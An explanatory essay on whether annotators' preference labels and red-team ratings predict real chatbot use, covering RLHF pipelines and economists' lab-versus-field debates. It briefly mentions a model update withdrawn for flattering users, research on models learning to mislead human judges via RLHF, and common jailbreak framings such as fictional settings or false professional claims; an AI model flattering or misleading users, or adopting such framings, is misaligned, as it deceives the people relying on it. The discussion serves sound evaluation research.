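# Do annotators' judgments of AI systems predict what happens in real use?

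## What annotators are asked, and what their answers are meant to predict

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, get most of their knowledge from a first stage of training on huge collections of text. After this stage, a model can continue a passage but is bad at answering questions, so developers use human judgment to improve its answers. They recruit annotators, also called raters, to read two responses to the same question and record which is better. Developers train models on these recorded judgments, called preference labels, and rely on similar judgments when they choose which model to release. They also recruit people to provoke a model into misbehaving and rate how badly it failed. These ratings are called red-team judgments.

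Unlike users, annotators do not have to send the email, follow the advice or maintain the code they judge. Once a model is deployed, meaning that people use it for their own purposes, the annotators' earlier judgments are useful largely to the extent that they predict what those people do and what happens to them. These judgments can mislead. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users.

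### From one prompt to a trained model

The standard way of training on preference labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks it into four steps. Annotators rank a model's possible outputs. Where several people judged the same output, the developer combines their rankings. A second model, the reward model, learns from the results to score any output. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring outputs more often.

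The companies behind the leading chatbots do not publish full details of how they do this, but the chip maker NVIDIA has documented its procedure for a public dataset of about 40,000 comparisons. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, took prompts from two collections of conversations people held with ChatGPT. They filtered out potentially unsafe material and had two models from a pool of 17 respond to each prompt. Three to five annotators then independently compared the two responses. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part, recruited through the vendors Scale AI and Translated. Those who judged code needed work experience in software engineering.

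NVIDIA's annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and choose a number from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to +3 (Response 2 is much better). The scale has no zero, so they can't call a tie, but they can declare that neither response is valid. They also write a sentence or two of justification. They may check facts with a search engine but may not consult a language model. Under NVIDIA's guidelines, overall helpfulness matters most, then correctness, then clarity. Annotators should consider length only if the responses are otherwise tied, and then slightly prefer the shorter one. Each rating therefore reflects both the annotator's personal reaction and NVIDIA's rules.

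Suppose four annotators enter −1, +1, +2 and +2. The team keeps the three annotations that agree most (+1, +2 and +2), averages them and rounds to the nearest whole number, which gives +2. The final label does not reflect the annotator who preferred Response 1. If the closest three annotations lie more than two points apart, the team discards the comparison. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of this dataset, gives the example of −3, −1, 2 and 3, where the closest three (−1, 2 and 3) span four points. An average that rounds to zero is not useful for training either. In that earlier dataset, the rule about spread removed 10% of tasks, and 22% of samples averaged out to zero.

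The surviving labels go to the reward model, which is usually a language model modified to output a single number. Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives the standard formula for connecting those numbers to human choices, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If A scores one point higher than B, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. In training, the penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the response people chose. In the 73% case, the penalty is 0.31 if they chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. NVIDIA's team multiplies the penalty by the strength of the preference, so the carpet label of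 +2 counts twice as much as a +1.

The formula uses only the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding ten points to both leaves the prediction unchanged. A reward model trained this way learns to rank responses, but the training does not set a score at which a response becomes good enough or dangerous.

In the last step, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. NVIDIA's team did this with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, and raised its score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, from 62.4 to 87.0. A language model, rather than users, graded the Arena Hard responses.

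Labels collected for one project can also influence later ones. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, uses a reward model that others had already built and collects no new human judgments. For mathematics and some programming tasks, developers can skip preference labels because a program can check the answer. Preference labels matter most for requests that a program cannot check, such as a story or a piece of advice.

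Red-team judgments come from separate work, in which a red-teamer chooses a kind of harm, such as instructions for a weapon or encouragement of self-harm, and writes prompts meant to draw it out of the model. If a direct request fails, a fictional setting, a false claim of professional need or a slow build-up of innocent questions may succeed. Developers also use other models to write attacks. The red-teamer, a second rater or an automated classifier then records whether the model failed, or grades how serious the failure was. The usual summary is the attack success rate, which is 15% if 30 of 200 attempts succeed. To convert this rate per attack into a rate per ordinary conversation, one would need to know how often users try anything similar.

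### What a judgment could be predicting

A label may not be a prediction at all. Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators might play. They might extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They might supply evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they might, as a representative group, have some authority to decide how a system should behave. In that case their vote settles the matter, and there is no further fact for them to be wrong about.

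If annotators are meant to extend the designers' judgment, their labels should predict what the designers would say, but designers may disagree with one another. In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues cite an early experiment in which researchers and freelance workers agreed on 46% of judgments in a summarization task. On a small subset of the experiment's tasks, the researchers agreed with one another only 60% of the time. If developers instead treat annotators' preference for a system as evidence that it will serve users better, that prediction can be checked against what happens in real use.

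Which events, though? The real-world quantity that a judgment should predict is its criterion, and AI developers have at least three in mind:

- **What users choose or do.** They pick one response over another, come back the next day or cancel a subscription.
- **Whether users are better off.** *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) puts this as whether using a system improves people's abilities, decisions and learning over time.
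- **How often the model causes harm.** The victim may be someone who never used it, such as the target of a fraud.

A single label can be right about one criterion and wrong about another. For example, a student asks for help with an essay, and the model can respond with either a finished essay or a set of questions to think through. An annotator prefers the finished essay, and so does the student, so the label correctly predicts the student's choice. If the student would have learned more from the questions, the label is wrong about which response is more beneficial.

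Predictions also differ in scope. A developer may want to know which response wins on one prompt, which of two models is better across everything users ask, or how often some event will happen. Predicting one of these correctly does not guarantee predicting the others. For example, a developer might compare models A and B on 100 prompts, 50 about code and 50 about writing letters, with annotators who always choose the response users would have chosen. A wins 45 of the code prompts and 15 of the letter prompts, 60 in all, and looks like the better model. But if 80% of real requests are for letters and 20% are for code, users will prefer A only 42% of the time (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30%), so the ranking is wrong even though every label was correct.

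Conversely, labels that are unreliable on individual prompts can still rank two models correctly. Suppose users would prefer model A to model B on 600 of 1,000 prompts that represent real use, and annotators agree with users 70% of the time. If the annotators' errors are random, A would win 540 comparisons on average (600 × 0.7 + 400 × 0.3), and the chance of B coming out ahead is well under 1%.

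How often a model fails is harder to predict from annotators' judgments. If a model gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 requests, a test of 100 prompts will miss the problem about nine times in ten. A comparison is also not a natural way to record dangerous advice, since one of two dangerous responses can still be better than the other. HelpSteer3 annotators could reject both responses, but the team removed a pair from the dataset if even one annotator did so.

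A reward model can be better at comparing responses to one prompt yet worse at comparing responses across prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) trained small reward models on helpfulness ratings, with or without also training them to match the average rating of each prompt's responses. Each model then selected the best 30% of responses from a pool covering 1,123 prompts. At the larger of two model sizes, models trained without the averages were slightly better at picking the winner on a single prompt (76.1% correct against 75.3%), but the responses they selected from the whole pool were rated 0.118 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4. These effects are small, and the study measured them using annotators' ratings, not user behavior. They arise because, under the Bradley–Terry formula, shifting all the scores for one prompt by the same amount doesn't change which response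 wins on that prompt, but it does change how those responses compare with responses to other prompts.

### From hired annotators to users' own behavior

Hired annotators stand furthest from ordinary use. They judge responses to other people's prompts, for pay and under instructions.

Volunteers on public comparison sites are somewhat closer to real users. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors type their own prompt, read responses from two unnamed models and vote. But some visitors come to try out models and have no task to finish.

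Users also judge responses inside a product, by clicking a thumbs up or thumbs down or by choosing between two responses that ChatGPT occasionally displays side by side. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, argue that users are the best judges of responses to their own questions, but that nobody checks their work or gives them a reason to take care. A company can add test questions with known answers to a hired annotator's queue, but it can't do that with a user's own requests. Cai and Li write the chance that a user picks response A as 1/2 + η(p − 1/2), where p is the share of all people who would prefer A and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If 80% of people would prefer A, a fully attentive user picks it 80% of the time, while a user with an attentiveness of 0.25 picks it 57.5% of the time, which is close to chance.

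The evidence closest to real use is what users do afterwards without being asked for a verdict, such as whether they copy the response, rephrase the question or return the following week. Even this needs interpretation. In *Too Good to Be Real*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers from the question-and-answer sites Zhihu and Quora and the forum site Reddit, along with the votes each had received. They treat votes as signals of engagement, not direct measures of preference, and rank an answer only against other answers to the same question, because raw counts also depend on how many people saw it. Judgments made closer to real use require less extrapolation, but they can still be inaccurate.

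### Reliability and predictive validity

Reliability and predictive validity are easy to confuse. Reliability is how far repeated measurements of the same thing agree, whether the same person judges twice or several people judge once. Predictive validity is how well a measurement predicts the outcome it is meant to predict. For AI systems, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) defines it as whether a score predicts performance in real deployment. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) applies the idea to rankings of models, where it means how closely the models' order on a test matches their order on cases outside it.

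Dataset builders routinely report reliability. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues used a version of Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 when annotators agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely. The raw annotations scored 0.489. The score rose to 0.843 after they kept the three closest annotations for each task and dropped tasks with widely split ratings, and to 0.878 after they also removed tasks whose ratings averaged zero. HelpSteer3-Preference reports 0.890 after similar filtering. Some of that rise is arithmetic, because keeping the three closest of five ratings increases agreement even if all five people answered at random. The high figures describe only the labels that were kept, so they don't predict how a new annotator or a user would respond to the tasks that were removed.

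The same person's answers can also be inconsistent. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that RLHF assumes people hold a preference before anyone asks, and that the task captures it. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that respondents often form an opinion on the spot. In PRISM, a public dataset of ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that scores differed by at least 15 points in about 20% of the pairs of prompts with similar meanings that they examined.

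In classical test theory, the correlation between a measurement and any outcome it is meant to predict cannot exceed the square root of the measurement's reliability. If the raw kappa of 0.489 is taken as a rough estimate of one annotator's reliability, the correlation between that annotator's answers and users' behavior could be at most 0.70. Averaging several annotators' answers raises this limit.

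High reliability does not guarantee that annotators' labels predict what users want. If users want short responses, annotators who all reward length will agree with one another and still be consistently wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) likewise argues that cleaning up a test set's annotations does not by itself establish that scores track anything outside the test. Ghafouri and colleagues count the prediction of actual choices among the marks of a genuine preference. Agreement among annotators cannot show that their labels predict those choices, so someone has to observe the choices and compare them with the labels.

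## What economists found when they compared laboratory and field behavior

Experimental economists have argued for nearly twenty years over whether people behave the same way in studies as elsewhere. Much of the argument concerns short games for real money, which researchers use to measure generosity, trust and cooperation. The players are usually student volunteers, and they know a researcher is recording their choices. Many economists nevertheless took the results as a guide to behavior in "the field", their term for markets, workplaces and other settings where people act for their own reasons.

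The economists Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, objected to assuming that people behave the same way outside the laboratory. They argued that people's choices depend not only on money but also on moral considerations, scrutiny by others, the context, who decides to take part, and how much is at stake. Annotators and chatbot users also differ in most of these respects.

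### A model of watched choices

Levitt and List write a person's satisfaction with a choice as the sum of two parts:

U_i(a, v, n, s) = M_i(a, v, n, s) + W_i(a, v)

Here i is the person, a is the action, and U is the person's total satisfaction, which economists call utility. W is the part of U that comes from wealth, and M is the part that comes from moral feelings such as guilt or pride. The stakes, v, are the amount of money the decision involves. The letter n stands for the strength of the social norm against the action, and s for scrutiny, or how closely other people observe the choice.

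Scrutiny appears only in M, the moral term, so it can change a choice only if the choice has a moral side. Someone choosing between a stock fund and a bond fund picks the one they expect to make more money, whether or not anyone is watching.

Suppose a dealer can save $5 by selling a customer a card with a hidden flaw. If the guilt feels as bad as losing $3, the dealer comes out $2 ahead by cheating. If a researcher is watching and the discomfort rises to $8, the dealer does better by being honest. The same reasoning applies when someone chooses how many dollars, a, to give away. That person keeps giving until one more dollar adds as much to M as it takes from W, or ∂M/∂a = −∂W/∂a. Scrutiny increases what an extra dollar adds to M without changing what it takes from W, so the person gives more.

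The effect of raising the stakes, v, is harder to predict because v appears in both the money and moral terms. If the dealer is still being observed but the saving from cheating rises to $50, the guilt rises too because the customer loses more. The dealer cheats if the guilt rises to $30 but stays honest if it rises tenfold to $80. Levitt and List expect that money typically matters more relative to morality as stakes rise, but they allow for exceptions.

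In a typical laboratory session, participants are watched closely and little money is at stake. Both conditions should make them look kinder and more honest than they would be in a large anonymous market. But people may behave even better on television or in front of their children than they do in any laboratory. Levitt found no evidence that contestants on the televised quiz show *The Weakest Link* discriminated against Black people or women, and the cameras may be part of the reason.

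### Card dealers and dictators

List tested the prediction about scrutiny on people who trade sports cards for a living or as a hobby. In the first experiment, experienced traders played a standard laboratory game in which a buyer offers a price and the seller then chooses the quality of the goods. Sellers could take a high price and deliver poor quality without breaking any rule, but they mostly rewarded higher offers with better quality, as students do. A second laboratory experiment used real baseball cards, whose value depends on small differences in condition that an untrained buyer can't see. Professional graders assessed the cards afterwards, and their grades showed that sellers had again given better cards to buyers who paid more.

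List then sent buyers to the floor of a card show to make similar offers to dealers who didn't know they were in an experiment. Price and quality were barely related when dealers believed that nobody could have the card graded, or when they didn't expect to see the buyer again. Dealers delivered high quality when the buyer could verify it and might come back, so the behavior that looked like fairness in the laboratory was closer to protecting a reputation on the trading floor.

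The second main piece of evidence comes from the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, receives money and decides how much to give a second player, who has no say. Across 616 versions of the game, dictators gave away 28% of the money on average, and about 64% gave something, according to a meta-analysis cited in *An experimental study of information transparency and social preferences on donation behaviors*. Selfish players would give nothing, so many economists read the gifts as a measure of altruism.

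Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues found that 22 of 48 dictators (46%) gave at least $3 out of $10 under ordinary conditions, but 12 of 77 (16%) did when the experimenter could not connect a decision with the person who made it. Levitt and List note in their footnotes that data from two other teams cast doubt on this effect. They also repeat the economist George Loewenstein's objection that elaborate secrecy may itself suggest to participants that the experimenter expects them to do something unacceptable. Haley and Fessler tested the effect of being watched by putting a picture of a pair of eyes on the dictator's computer screen, and the share of dictators who gave anything rose from 55% to 88%.

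Evidence is mixed on whether higher stakes reduce generosity. When Carpenter, Verhoogen and Burks raised the sum being divided from $10 to $100, the median offer fell from 40% to 20%, though it rose in dollars from $4 to $20. Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren compared $10 with $40 and found no perceptible difference in offers. In trust and gift-exchange games that Fehr and colleagues ran in Russia, fairness mattered at both low and high stakes. Scrutiny is therefore a better-supported reason than low stakes to distrust laboratory generosity.

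### The same people inside and outside the laboratory

Card dealers as a group behaved differently when unobserved, but the people who are most generous in a game could still be the most generous outside it. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) tested this in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* with 363 volunteers, mostly current and former students of the University of London.

Each volunteer came to a laboratory at the London School of Economics on three days of the same week. On the first day they filled in a questionnaire about past good deeds, such as giving to charity or carrying a stranger's belongings. On the second they played seven games, once each, for real money: two dictator games, two ultimatum games, two trust games and a public-goods game. In an ultimatum game, the second player can reject the proposed split and leave both players with nothing. In a trust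 game, one player sends money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the second player decides how much to return. In the public-goods game, four players choose how much to pay into a shared pot. The games yielded eight kinds of decision.

On the third day, the volunteers did an unrelated task and received £30 in a fixed mix of notes and coins, so that everyone had change. They left one at a time. Outside, a research assistant was waiting with a request that seemed unrelated to the study. Each volunteer faced one of five situations.

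| Request | People | Helped or gave | Smallest correlation significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help carry two boxes to the basement | 50 | 88% | 0.28 |
| Lend a phone for a quick call | 44 | 70% | 0.30 |
| Give to a children's charity | 59 | 58% | 0.26 |
| Give to an environmental charity | 73 | 33% | 0.23 |
| Give to the laboratory's research | 48 | 50% | 0.28 |

The last column is a calculation from the sample sizes, using the usual formula for a correlation.

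Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez correlated each of the eight game decisions with behavior in each situation, and also with giving in the three money situations combined. Only one of these 48 correlations was statistically significant at the 5% level, a correlation of 0.54 between the amount people sent in the trust game and the amount they gave to the children's charity. Chance alone would produce two or three such results in 48 tests (48 × 0.05 = 2.4), so the researchers think it is probably spurious. The games predicted the questionnaire answers slightly better. Three of the eight decisions correlated with the total score, none above 0.20.

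The games measured something consistent, but there was little sign that it predicted behavior in the field. Two-thirds of the correlations between pairs of game decisions were significant, and people who gave more in the dictator game also tended to return more in the trust game (a correlation of 0.50).

The sample is too small to show that no relationship exists. If the true correlation were 0.3, a test on 50 people would detect it a little more than half the time. Four of the eight decisions came from only half the players, leaving roughly 22 to 37 people for each correlation, and with 25 people the chance of detection falls to about 30%. In the box-carrying test, 44 of the 50 people (88%) helped, so the result depends heavily on how the six who refused had played the games. One coefficient in the researchers' regression for this test was 142.81, probably because there were too few refusals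 to fit the model reliably. A single request on a single afternoon is also a noisy measure of how helpful someone is, and that noise lowers any correlation with behavior in the games.

The published version, *On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019), adds a meta-analysis of earlier studies. List, whose own work had helped start the argument, accepted the paper as editor for *Management Science*. The later count, which leaves out the combined money measure, is one significant correlation in 40. LSE's own summary, *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab*, reports that none remains significant after correcting for the number of tests, and that about one-third of the correlations across all the studies in the meta-analysis were significant. *Variability in repeated economic games* reports an average correlation of 0.14 in the meta-analysis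 and 0.03 in the new experiment.

A correlation of 0.14 is weak but above zero. If both measures follow a bell curve, then of two people chosen at random, the one who was more generous in the game will also be more generous outside it about 54% of the time. If all 40 pairings in the London experiment had a true correlation of 0.14, five or six should have reached significance on average, even with samples this small, but only one did. The 40 results aren't independent, because the same people supplied several of them, so the count could be low by chance. Still, the small sample does not fully explain the result, and the most plausible reading is that these games are very poor predictors of who will help.

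Of the 27 earlier studies that Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez list, eight report a clear correlation between behavior in games and behavior in the field, five report none, and the rest are mixed. Fehr and Leibbrandt had 114 Brazilian fishermen play a public-goods game. Those who contributed more tended to use shrimp traps with larger holes, which let young shrimp escape and so preserve the stock for everyone. Karlan studied 864 women in a Peruvian lending program. Those who returned more money in a trust game were better at repaying their loans, but, contrary to expectation, those who sent more money as the first player were worse at it, and contributions in a public-goods game did not predict repayment. Researchers and journals are more likely to publish a correlation than the lack of one, so the eight successes may overstate how often games predict field behavior.

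It is also unclear which field behavior a game should predict. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, reviewed 52 papers from leading economics journals and found that 34 (65%) named real settings their games should relate to, ranging from charity and taxation to tipping and sibling rivalry. Without an agreed criterion, a researcher can explain away a failed prediction by saying that the game was not meant to predict that behavior.

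### Camerer's reply

In 2011, the behavioral economist Colin Camerer published a critical reply to Levitt and List, which Kessler and Vesterlund (2015) summarize in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*. Camerer argued that the differences between laboratory and field affect behavior less than Levitt and List suggest, and that researchers can change most laboratory features to resemble a particular setting when they need to. He also distinguished experiments meant to guide policy, which must generalize, from experiments meant to uncover general principles, for which he thought it didn't matter whether the results generalize. Kessler and Vesterlund reject that last argument because a general principle should hold somewhere outside the laboratory where it was found.

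Camerer's boldest claim was that no replicated evidence shows laboratory results failing to generalize when researchers have deliberately matched the laboratory to the field. Al-Ubaydli and List disputed this in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics* (2013). Part of the disagreement concerns List's sports-card data, which Camerer had obtained and reanalyzed. Both sides accept that dealers supplied worse cards on the trading floor than in the laboratory at the same prices. But when Camerer focused on the observations he considered the closest match between the two settings and applied different statistical tests, some of List's results weakened from significant to marginal.

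Al-Ubaydli and List answered that Camerer had discarded hundreds of observations. These included sales made before anyone had announced a grading service, when neither local nor visiting dealers gave better cards for higher prices. This is a good objection, because List's design relied on comparing dealers with weaker and stronger reasons to protect their reputation. Their other objection, that economists seldom use two of Camerer's tests, is weaker because a test's popularity has no bearing on whether it suits the data. They supported it with a Google Scholar search and decided against simulations that would have compared how well the tests detect real effects.

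To show that laboratory results have repeatedly failed to hold in the field, Al-Ubaydli and List cite several studies in which scrutiny changed behavior. One used personnel records from a British fruit farm, where workers held back for the sake of their colleagues only when those colleagues could see them. This suggests that observation matters, but the study had no matched laboratory experiment to compare with the field. Benz and Meier did compare the two settings, by having students in Zurich divide money between themselves and two university charities that had also asked them for donations in ordinary life. Students who had never given to the charities gave away much of their laboratory money, 60% according to Levitt and List and 75% according to Al-Ubaydli and List. Benz and Meier also found that giving in the two settings was positively correlated, so the laboratory helped somewhat to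 identify donors even though it greatly exaggerated how much people gave.

Besides scrutiny, the task itself can also cause such gaps. Stoop and colleagues had recreational fishermen play a cooperation game at their fishing pond. The fishermen knew they were in an experiment, yet they cooperated little, whereas players of the equivalent laboratory game usually cooperate a good deal. The team ruled out the type of participant and the laboratory itself as causes, and found that people behaved differently when the decision was about fishing than when it was an abstract choice with the same payoffs.

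Al-Ubaydli and List add that people who agree to join a study may differ from those who refuse. Slonim and colleagues invited 892 economics students to a laboratory session and found that those with less income and more free time, among others, were more likely to attend. But List's field studies have found little evidence that such differences matter.

The two sides are partly defending different claims, so both can be right. Camerer's claim is about experiments carefully matched to one setting, while Levitt and List criticized using ordinary games to measure behavior in every setting.

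### Direction, size and rank

Kessler and Vesterlund think that much of the dispute wrongly focuses on the size of effects. They argue that most laboratory studies aim to find an effect's direction, such as whether telling donors about earlier gifts makes them give more or less. Levitt and List themselves say that such qualitative findings are likely to generalize even when the magnitudes don't.

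Suppose an outcome Y depends on many causes, Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, X_N), and an experiment changes only X₁. For the size of the effect to carry over to a place where the other causes differ, the effect must not depend on those causes, and each unit of X₁ must have the same effect. The requirement for the direction to carry over is much weaker, since Y only has to keep moving the same way as X₁ increases, whatever the values of the other causes. For example, a photograph of the recipient might raise the average gift from $3 to $4 in a laboratory and from 20 cents to 30 cents on the street. The effect is ten times larger in the laboratory, but the photograph increases giving in both places.

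Predicting which individuals will give most is harder still. Suppose one person gives $5 when watched and nothing otherwise, while another gives $3 in both situations. The first looks more generous in the laboratory, where both are watched, but gives less outside it. Both may still give a little more when they see a photograph, so an experiment can correctly show that the photograph increases giving but rank the two people in the wrong order. Averaging over a large group helps identify the direction of the photograph's effect because individual participants' quirks partly cancel out, but it doesn't help predict how much a particular person will give.

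List's study of sellers in open-air markets suggests that an experiment can match the overall rate of a behavior without predicting which individuals will engage in it. Sellers agreed among themselves to keep prices up, and List measured how often they broke the agreement. The overall rate of cheating in the market was closest to the rate among students in an abstract laboratory game, but that game was a poor guide to individual sellers. The best predictor of whether a particular seller would cheat was that seller's behavior in experiments that resembled the market. The comparison covers only 17 sellers, so it is suggestive at most.

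There is some direct evidence that effects found in the laboratory have the same direction in the field. Andreoni and Vesterlund found in the laboratory that women's giving changes less than men's when the cost of giving changes. The same difference appears in American data on charitable donations and tax rates, and in data on restaurant tips. Frigau, Medda and Pelligra (2019), in *From the Field to the Lab*, compared laboratory participants with a representative sample of the population. The two groups showed a similar directional pattern in simple dictator games, but differed in some ways when giving was costly.

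Kessler and Vesterlund describe two cases in which laboratory results failed to predict even the direction of an effect in the field. One is the all-pay auction for charity, in which everyone pays what they bid, including the losers. Theory and laboratory experiments both indicated that this format raises more money than the alternatives. When researchers tried it with real donors, contributions fell because many people declined to take part. The laboratory experiments were based on the assumption that everyone would bid.

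The other case is the Dutch auction, in which the price drops until somebody accepts it. Dutch auctions earned sellers less than sealed-bid auctions in early laboratory studies, but more in a field study. Katok and Kwasnica later produced both results in a laboratory by changing how fast the price fell. In the early laboratory studies, the price had fallen by about 1% or 2% of the maximum price every second, while the price in the field study fell by about 5% a day.

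Kessler and Vesterlund attribute both reversals to features that the experimenters had left out, and say that no general difference between laboratory and field, such as scrutiny, is known to reverse an effect. This is a reasonable defense of laboratories as a method, but it is less useful to anyone who wants a forecast and can't tell in advance which omitted feature will matter.

The length of a study can affect whether laboratory and field behavior match. Gneezy and List gave some workers an unexpected pay rise as a gift, and their output went up, as laboratory games would suggest. By the fourth hour the effect had disappeared. Camerer counted the early match as a success for laboratory experiments. Al-Ubaydli and List replied that the original experiments were supposed to explain wages and unemployment, which depend on how people work over periods much longer than an hour.

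### What carries over to annotation

Most labels have little in common with the choices in Levitt and List's model. When an annotator decides which of two explanations of photosynthesis is clearer, neither answer costs anyone money or breaks a norm. If the pay is the same either way, the wealth term W is equal for both responses and the moral term M is close to zero, so the model doesn't predict an error in either direction. The judgment is closer to a hypothetical choice than to a dictator game. Pay mainly affects effort, since an annotator paid by the task earns more by reading less carefully. Less careful reading makes the labels noisier, but the model doesn't predict which response the noise will favor.

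Some prompts do have a moral side. Suppose a user asks for an excuse to get out of work, and one response drafts a convincing lie while the other recommends telling the truth. Someone alone with a chatbot may well prefer the lie, but an annotator whose employer will see the answer has a reason to choose honesty. Players in the dictator game have to give up money to look generous, which limits the effect. The annotator's W is the same for both choices, so even a slight wish to look respectable could decide the label. If the economists' model is right, annotators and users should differ most on requests that people would be embarrassed to make in public, with annotators tending to prefer the more respectable response. None of the economists' experiments tested this.

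Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez's weak correlations show how well a person's rank in a game predicts their rank outside it. This is less relevant to annotation than it may seem, because developers rarely need to predict how a particular annotator would behave as a user. They need to know which response or model users will prefer, and for that they can average over many annotators. The direction of an effect is a closer parallel. By Kessler and Vesterlund's reasoning, if annotators on average like a change to a model, users on average should like it too, unless something missing from the annotation task reverses the preference.

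The charity auctions suggest one reason annotators' judgments might not predict real use. Laboratory bidders had to bid, while real donors could walk away. Similarly, annotators have to read both responses before they choose, but users can stop reading or switch to another product. For that reason alone, annotators could prefer a long, thorough response that users would not. Timing may also matter. Laboratory sessions tend to last an hour or less, so researchers usually measure outcomes straight after the treatment, as Coppock and Green (2015) point out. Annotators also judge responses early, often before anyone has sent the letter or relied on the code.

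AI developers can observe real behavior more easily than the economists could. List had to send disguised buyers to a card show to observe dealers who didn't know they were in an experiment. A company with a chatbot can run an A/B test, which randomly gives users different versions of a product and compares what they do. If annotators prefer one version of a model, the company can give that version to half its users and the other version to the rest, then see whether users' behavior favors the same one.

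## Scrutiny, pay and the absence of consequences

An annotator who prefers the worse of two explanations of a tax rule still gets paid and doesn't risk the penalty that a user might face for following it. But someone may check the annotator's answer against a reference answer or other annotators' answers, while hardly anyone watches what a user does with a chatbot. Pay and checking can make annotators careful even without consequences like the user's, but only about what the company measures.

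### What the pay rewards

Suppose a company pays 50 cents per comparison. An annotator who reads both responses carefully in six minutes earns $5 an hour, and one who skims them in two minutes earns $15. Hourly pay removes the reason to hurry, but annotators earn the same whether or not they read carefully. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared how well people and language models work out whether "they" refers to one person or several. The researchers had to discard the work of 23 of their 41 crowdworkers but still pay all 41, so the cost of 100 usable examples rose from $40.98 to $93.33.

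A company can pay annotators a bonus for scoring well on test questions with known answers. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) conclude that such questions should have highly certain answers and look like the rest of the work. Annotators who can recognize a test question can save their effort for it. In the paper's experiments, the test questions revealed annotators' behavior better than a traditional survey check, which tells respondents to pick a particular answer.

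Catching a half-hearted annotator takes many test questions. Someone who judges half the pairs correctly and flips a coin for the rest will be right about 75% of the time. With a pass mark of 8 out of 10, this person passes 53% of the time. With a pass mark of 80 out of 100, the chance falls to about 15%.

Questions whose answers are certain also tend to be easy. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of annotators from the recruitment platform Prolific, used test questions on which earlier annotators had largely agreed. For one set of quotations, 13 or 14 of 15 people had given the same answer. Passing such a test shows that an annotator was reading, but it's weak evidence of how well they judge less clear cases.

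For close calls, a company could pay annotators for agreeing with one another. Suppose annotators earn a $1 bonus for matching a randomly chosen colleague. An annotator prefers response B but thinks 70% of colleagues prefer A. An honest answer earns 30 cents on average and answering A earns 70 cents, so the annotator earns more by guessing what others will say. If everyone does this, the labels are unanimous even though 30% of annotators prefer B. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 70–30 split corresponds to a score difference of 0.85, but with unanimous labels the difference grows without limit.

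If the developer wants to know what most users will choose, an annotator's accurate guess about the majority is useful. But the bonus rewards annotators for guessing what other annotators will choose, so it can reinforce any bias they share, such as a preference for longer responses.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Humans Help LLMs* that checking by experts also works poorly for preference labels, because annotators legitimately differ. They propose monitoring whether each annotator's own judgments are consistent. This allows for honest disagreement, but it would miss an annotator who always picks the longer response, because those judgments are consistent too.

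Where a right answer exists, a company can pay for accuracy, but the payments can also encourage annotators to overstate their confidence. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid students to judge whether computer programs were correct. A correct verdict earned $9 if the student claimed to be certain and $4 for claiming 75% confidence. A wrong verdict earned $1 and $2 respectively, and "unsure" always earned $2. The scheme rewarded correct verdicts, but a student who was guessing would still make $5 on average by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and only $2 by answering "unsure". The team wanted to discourage "unsure" answers and warned readers not to treat the stated confidence as a true probability.

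### Choices that cost nothing

Even a conscientious annotator is answering a hypothetical question about which response would be better for somebody who needed it. Economists have long worried about hypothetical questions because they often ask people what they would pay for things with no market price, such as a cleaner river. Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay.

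*Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, a meta-analysis of 462 observations from 87 studies, found that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of about two. Some studies with extreme ratios pull this average up, so the typical gap is smaller. Researchers sometimes warn respondents about the bias before asking, a technique known as "cheap talk". *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (2019), which pooled 67 studies, found that these warnings lower stated values by about 20% on average, so a value that was double the true amount would still be 60% too high.

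People can exaggerate how much they would pay for two options and still rank them correctly. For example, someone might say $20 for A and $12 for B but really be willing to pay $10 and $6. This bias does more damage when an annotator has to judge whether a response is good enough to use. *Task familiarity and contextual cues predict hypothetical bias in a meta-analysis* (2012) found that the size of the bias depends partly on how familiar the task is, and annotators often judge requests they would never make themselves.

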